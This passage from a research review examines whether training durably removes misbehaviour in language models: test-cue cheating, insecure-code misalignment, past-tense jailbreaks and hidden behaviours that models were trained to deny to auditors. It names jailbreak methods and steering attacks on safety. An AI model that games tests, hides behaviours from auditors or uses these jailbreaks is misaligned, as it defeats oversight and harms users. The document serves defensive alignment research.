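| Treatment | Exploit rate after treatment | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
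|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The gap in the first column, between 5.9% and 2.0%, is only four or five questions per run, averaged over three runs. The test has 200 questions, and the models answer fewer than 120 of them correctly without the cue. The methods differ more clearly after retraining. If the organism's 70.3% is taken as the original score, retraining on 2,000 cheating examples restored 46% of the cheating that supervised fine-tuning had suppressed and 29% of what PEARL had suppressed.

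This was a mild test, however, because 2,000 examples at 128 per update make about 16 updates, and the training that taught the model to cheat used about 190. When the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold, cheating returned strongly after every treatment, and PEARL no longer led on this task.

PEARL did worse than supervised fine-tuning in one case, on the smaller model Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate was lower with PEARL at first (1.6% against 3.9%), but the two methods were level at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples. After 2,000, the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning cheated much less. He et al. point out that supervised fine-tuning can target a narrow cue directly, with examples that contain the cue and the right answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of examples gave the opposite ranking on GPT-OSS-20B.

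Nobody can write such targeted examples for the insecure-code organism, and PEARL had its clearest advantage there. The organism gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety data lowered this to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. After training on another 18,000 insecure-code examples, the rates were 14.8%, 6.3% and 1.7%, respectively. GPT-OSS-20B as released reached 26.5% after training on the same examples, so PEARL had made the model harder to corrupt than it was originally.

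Some of this advantage comes from extra computation, because PEARL can sample three times as many answers per prompt as ordinary GRPO. In versions that skipped the usual round of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO's misalignment rate after 18,000 examples fell from 3.2% to 1.5% when it sampled the same number of answers as PEARL, whose rate was 0.1%. The cut-off answers alone don't explain the result, because a supervised version that trained the model to follow them with a fixed correction reached a misalignment rate of 12.5%.

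GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards for this organism and judged the final answers, much as DistilBERT did in the sentiment experiment. He and colleagues checked the results with three other judges, and PEARL performed best with each.

The PEARL paper does not test activation scaling or any other change to the model's internals. All its durability tests use further training, so we don't know whether a PEARL-trained model would resist an attack like the one on the positive GPT-2. There is some reason to expect partial resistance, because PEARL trains the model to recover after it writes a bad word. But PEARL trains the model only on states that some text can produce, and Mishra and colleagues' proof suggests that steering usually creates states that no prompt can produce. Strong scaling could also disturb every token, leaving the model no normal step from which to recover.

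### Why reinforcement learning had looked fragile

An earlier project page by one of PEARL's authors reported much worse results for reinforcement learning. The project also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions and then tried to remove the habit. Supervised fine-tuning removed 83% of the cheating on average. PPO and GRPO removed from 0% to 98%, averaging 13%, depending on the model, the type of cue and the random seed. DPO failed in eight of nine conditions.

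The main difference is how often the models had learned to cheat. Those on the project page cheated on 98% to 100% of questions. When a model cheats in every sampled answer, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model cheats with the same probability on every attempt, it cheats in all four answers of a group 96% of the time when that probability is 99%, but only 24% of the time when it is 70%. The newer organisms cheated on about 70% of questions, and a fifth of their training examples contained no cue, so GRPO usually had some honest answers to reward.

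This would explain why GRPO left GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate unchanged at 98.5% in one kind of test on the project page, but lowered it from 70.3% to 6.6% in the newer paper. GRPO alone still did poorly on Qwen3-4B, where it left the exploit rate at 74.8% and cut accuracy on questions without a cue from 46.8% to 25.1%. Adding one round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO brought the exploit rate down to 1.3%.

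The sentiment experiment didn't have this problem, because its GPT-2 could already write positive reviews before PPO, so there were some to reward from the start. This helps explain how PPO could change the average tone so much while barely changing the weights.

### Repairing the heads that a jailbreak uses

Activation scaling can also strengthen a model's safety training. Some chat models refuse a harmful request but answer it when the user puts it in the past tense. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for this weakness and used scaling to train it out of the model.

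They compared the parts of the network involved when the past-tense version succeeded with those involved when the model refused both versions. A few attention heads appeared only in the successful attacks. Setting their output to zero in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 29%. Across the four models tested, doing this lowered the rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Zeroing random heads, a kind of control that the sentiment and toxicity experiments lacked, lowered it by 1 or 2 points.

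ASGuard then gives each of these heads a vector s of multipliers, one for each number in the head's output H:

H′ = H ⊙ s

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Gradient descent learns the multipliers, with the model's own weights frozen, so that the model refuses the past-tense requests. In the last stage, called preventative fine-tuning, the multipliers stay fixed while the whole model trains on examples of refusal. The researchers then remove them. The idea is that a model that has learned to refuse with the vulnerable heads held back will rely on other parts of the network, and will go on doing so afterwards.

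In the table, over-refusal is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model declines, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. Each of the last two columns gives the score before and after the full method.

| Model | Attack success before | Scaling only | Full method | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 13% | 8% | 28.9% / 66.8% | 68.2 / 68.2 |
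| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 37% | 8% | 12.9% / 70.5% | 74.2 / 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 26% | 19% | 70.5% / 88.0% | 72.2 / 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 17% | 9% | 43.5% / 69.2% | 60.5 / 60.6 |

The full method preserved general knowledge, although scaling alone had cut Gemma's MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3. Park and colleagues describe the repair as surgical, but it increased over-refusal. Qwen went from declining one in eight of the harmless test requests to declining seven in ten.

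ASGuard is best compared with ordinary fine-tuning at the same level of over-refusal, because a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more past-tense attacks. Park and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two mixtures of refusals and ordinary chat. On Llama, one mixture gave 21% attack success with 50.8% over-refusal, and the other gave 3% with 80.3%. Interpolating linearly between these points suggests that fine-tuning would allow about 11% attack success at ASGuard's level of over-refusal, compared with 8% for ASGuard. The same rough estimate for fine-tuning is 22% on Qwen and 17% on OLMo, compared with 8% and 9% for ASGuard.

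Gemma is the exception. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped the attack on it completely, with about as much over-refusal as ASGuard caused, but lowered its MMLU score to 43.1. Targeting the heads seems to help, but much more in some models than in others.

The repair also made other attacks less successful. For the Llama model trained only on past-tense requests, the success rate of attacks with adversarial strings fell from 15% to 1%, and the rate for attacks that rewrite a request in formal logic fell from 30% to 15%. Greater caution in general could explain some of this too.

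Park and colleagues repeated their search for vulnerable heads in the repaired Llama and found only one of the original eleven. A linear probe could still tell past from present tense using the heads' output, and for one head its accuracy rose from 71.88% to 73.44%. The researchers take this as a sign that the head became more specialised, but the rise amounts to one prompt in 64. It is safer to conclude that the head still detects tense but its output no longer has the same effect on refusal. Park and colleagues don't report whether amplifying the original heads would bring the vulnerability back.

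### Correcting activations while the model writes

Steering can correct a model at every token, whereas training tries to make it safe in advance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers gave the models system prompts telling them to hide a mistake or to be dismissive of someone in distress, then steered them towards honesty or compassion.

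Adding the same vector at every token worked, but it also changed tokens that needed no correction. It lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made the models repeat themselves in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues therefore also tried two selective methods. Let v be a direction of length 1 for honesty, let ρ = h · v be a token's position along it, and let m be the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. If ρ is at least m, the methods leave the token alone. Otherwise they apply one of these corrections:

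h′ = h + (s − ρ) v

h′ = h + 2α (m − ρ) v

The upper formula moves every dishonest token to the same target s, a typical value for honest text. The lower formula, at α = 1, reflects the token across the boundary m. If m is 0 and s is 2, a token at −3 moves to 2 under the upper formula and to 3 under the lower. A token at −0.1 also moves to 2 under the upper formula, but only to 0.1 under the lower, so reflection hardly changes borderline tokens. This may be why reflection preserved the models' abilities best and caused the least repetition.

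The same honesty vector also worked on a Llama model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% with the first rule. The restored share is

(79.4 − 46.2) / (56.3 − 46.2) ≈ 3.3

Steering therefore did more than reverse the fine-tuning. The vector also raises the ordinary model's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the fine-tuned model, once steered, ended up almost level with the steered ordinary one. This is encouraging for steering as a defence, but the harmful training is still in the weights, and its effect could return as soon as the steering stops. Herbster and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuning didn't rotate the honesty direction, but their result shows only that the old vector still works, which it could also do after a moderate rotation.

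Steering was less successful in a test on models that process images as well as text. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) built its steering vector from the difference between a misaligned, fine-tuned model and the original model. At the highest strength that kept the answers coherent, the misalignment score was 50.36 (lower is better). Further training on harmless data gave a score of 40.79, but neither method removed the harmful behaviour completely.

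Some steering vectors weaken refusal, which a defence of this kind must not do. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used optimization to find the single direction within a steering vector that causes most of the damage to safety. Removing it restored most of the lost safety, even against types of attack not used in the search, and only slightly reduced the vector's intended effect. In earlier tests by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, subtracting the usual refusal direction removed only about a fifth of the damage in most models. The harmful part of a steering vector may therefore be a single direction other than the usual refusal direction.

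### Drift back towards earlier behaviour

Alignment can also weaken without an attack. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models further and found that the models tended to return to their pretrained behaviour, a tendency the researchers call elasticity. The effects of alignment faded quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was close to its pretrained behaviour. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The researchers also give a theoretical argument, based on data compression, that further fine-tuning can weaken alignment orders of magnitude more than it weakens what the model learned in pretraining.

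Some of the retraining results can be read this way. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before it was taught to cheat. When the treated models trained on unrelated problems, their rates rose from below that level towards it, in one case from 5.9% to 11.1%. With the insecure-code organism, unrelated training after supervised fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 3.6% to 0.9%. The released model had rarely been misaligned (1.5%), so this too is a move towards earlier behaviour. The comparison is loose, because GPT-OSS-20B had gone through alignment training before its release, while Ji and colleagues studied the return to pretraining.

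If this reading is right, model organisms may make suppression look more durable than it usually is. Researchers add the bad behaviour late, to a model that mostly behaves well, so any drift back towards the model's earlier behaviour helps the treatment. GPT-2 learned its gloomy and toxic language in pretraining, so drift would work against the treatment. Training PEARL on a behaviour that comes from pretraining would show how much this matters.

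### Testing for removal from the inside

A model that no longer misbehaves may have lost the behaviour or merely stopped showing it. The earlier project page concluded that supervised fine-tuning had erased the cheating, because one treated group cheated on 34.3% of questions, close to the 33.0% for models that had never learned to cheat. But suppression could also produce similar rates. White-box interventions can help distinguish the two.

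The clearest example comes from AuditBench, a collection of models that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An auditor who only questioned these models could pass many of them as clean. In the benchmark, an automated investigator tries to identify the behaviour. Herbster and colleagues report that it succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases when it used selective honesty steering, compared with about 40% with the honesty steering in the original benchmark.

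A confession under steering does not prove that a model has a hidden behaviour, because strong steering might make it admit to things it never learned to do. An auditor also needs to know how often steering produces false confessions in a model without hidden behaviour. Finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, since another vector might have revealed one.

The same kind of comparison would improve a scaling test. PEARL's experiments already include three suitable models: the organism, the treated model, and the original, which never learned the behaviour from the added examples. One could find neurons whose amplification makes the organism cheat more, amplify them by the same factor in all three models, and repeat the test with matched random neurons. If the treated model reacted like the original, that would be evidence that the training had removed what the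 organism learned. If it cheated far more than the original, some of the habit would remain. The original is a necessary baseline because it also follows cues occasionally, so some increase in cheating would be normal.

Developers can also train models against internal attacks. Park and colleagues describe ReFAT (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which simulates the loss of the refusal direction during fine-tuning so that the model learns to refuse without it. A model trained this way should withstand that particular intervention, so testers have to use a different one. The adversarially trained model in Mishra and colleagues' study, for example, resisted their text attack but not steering.
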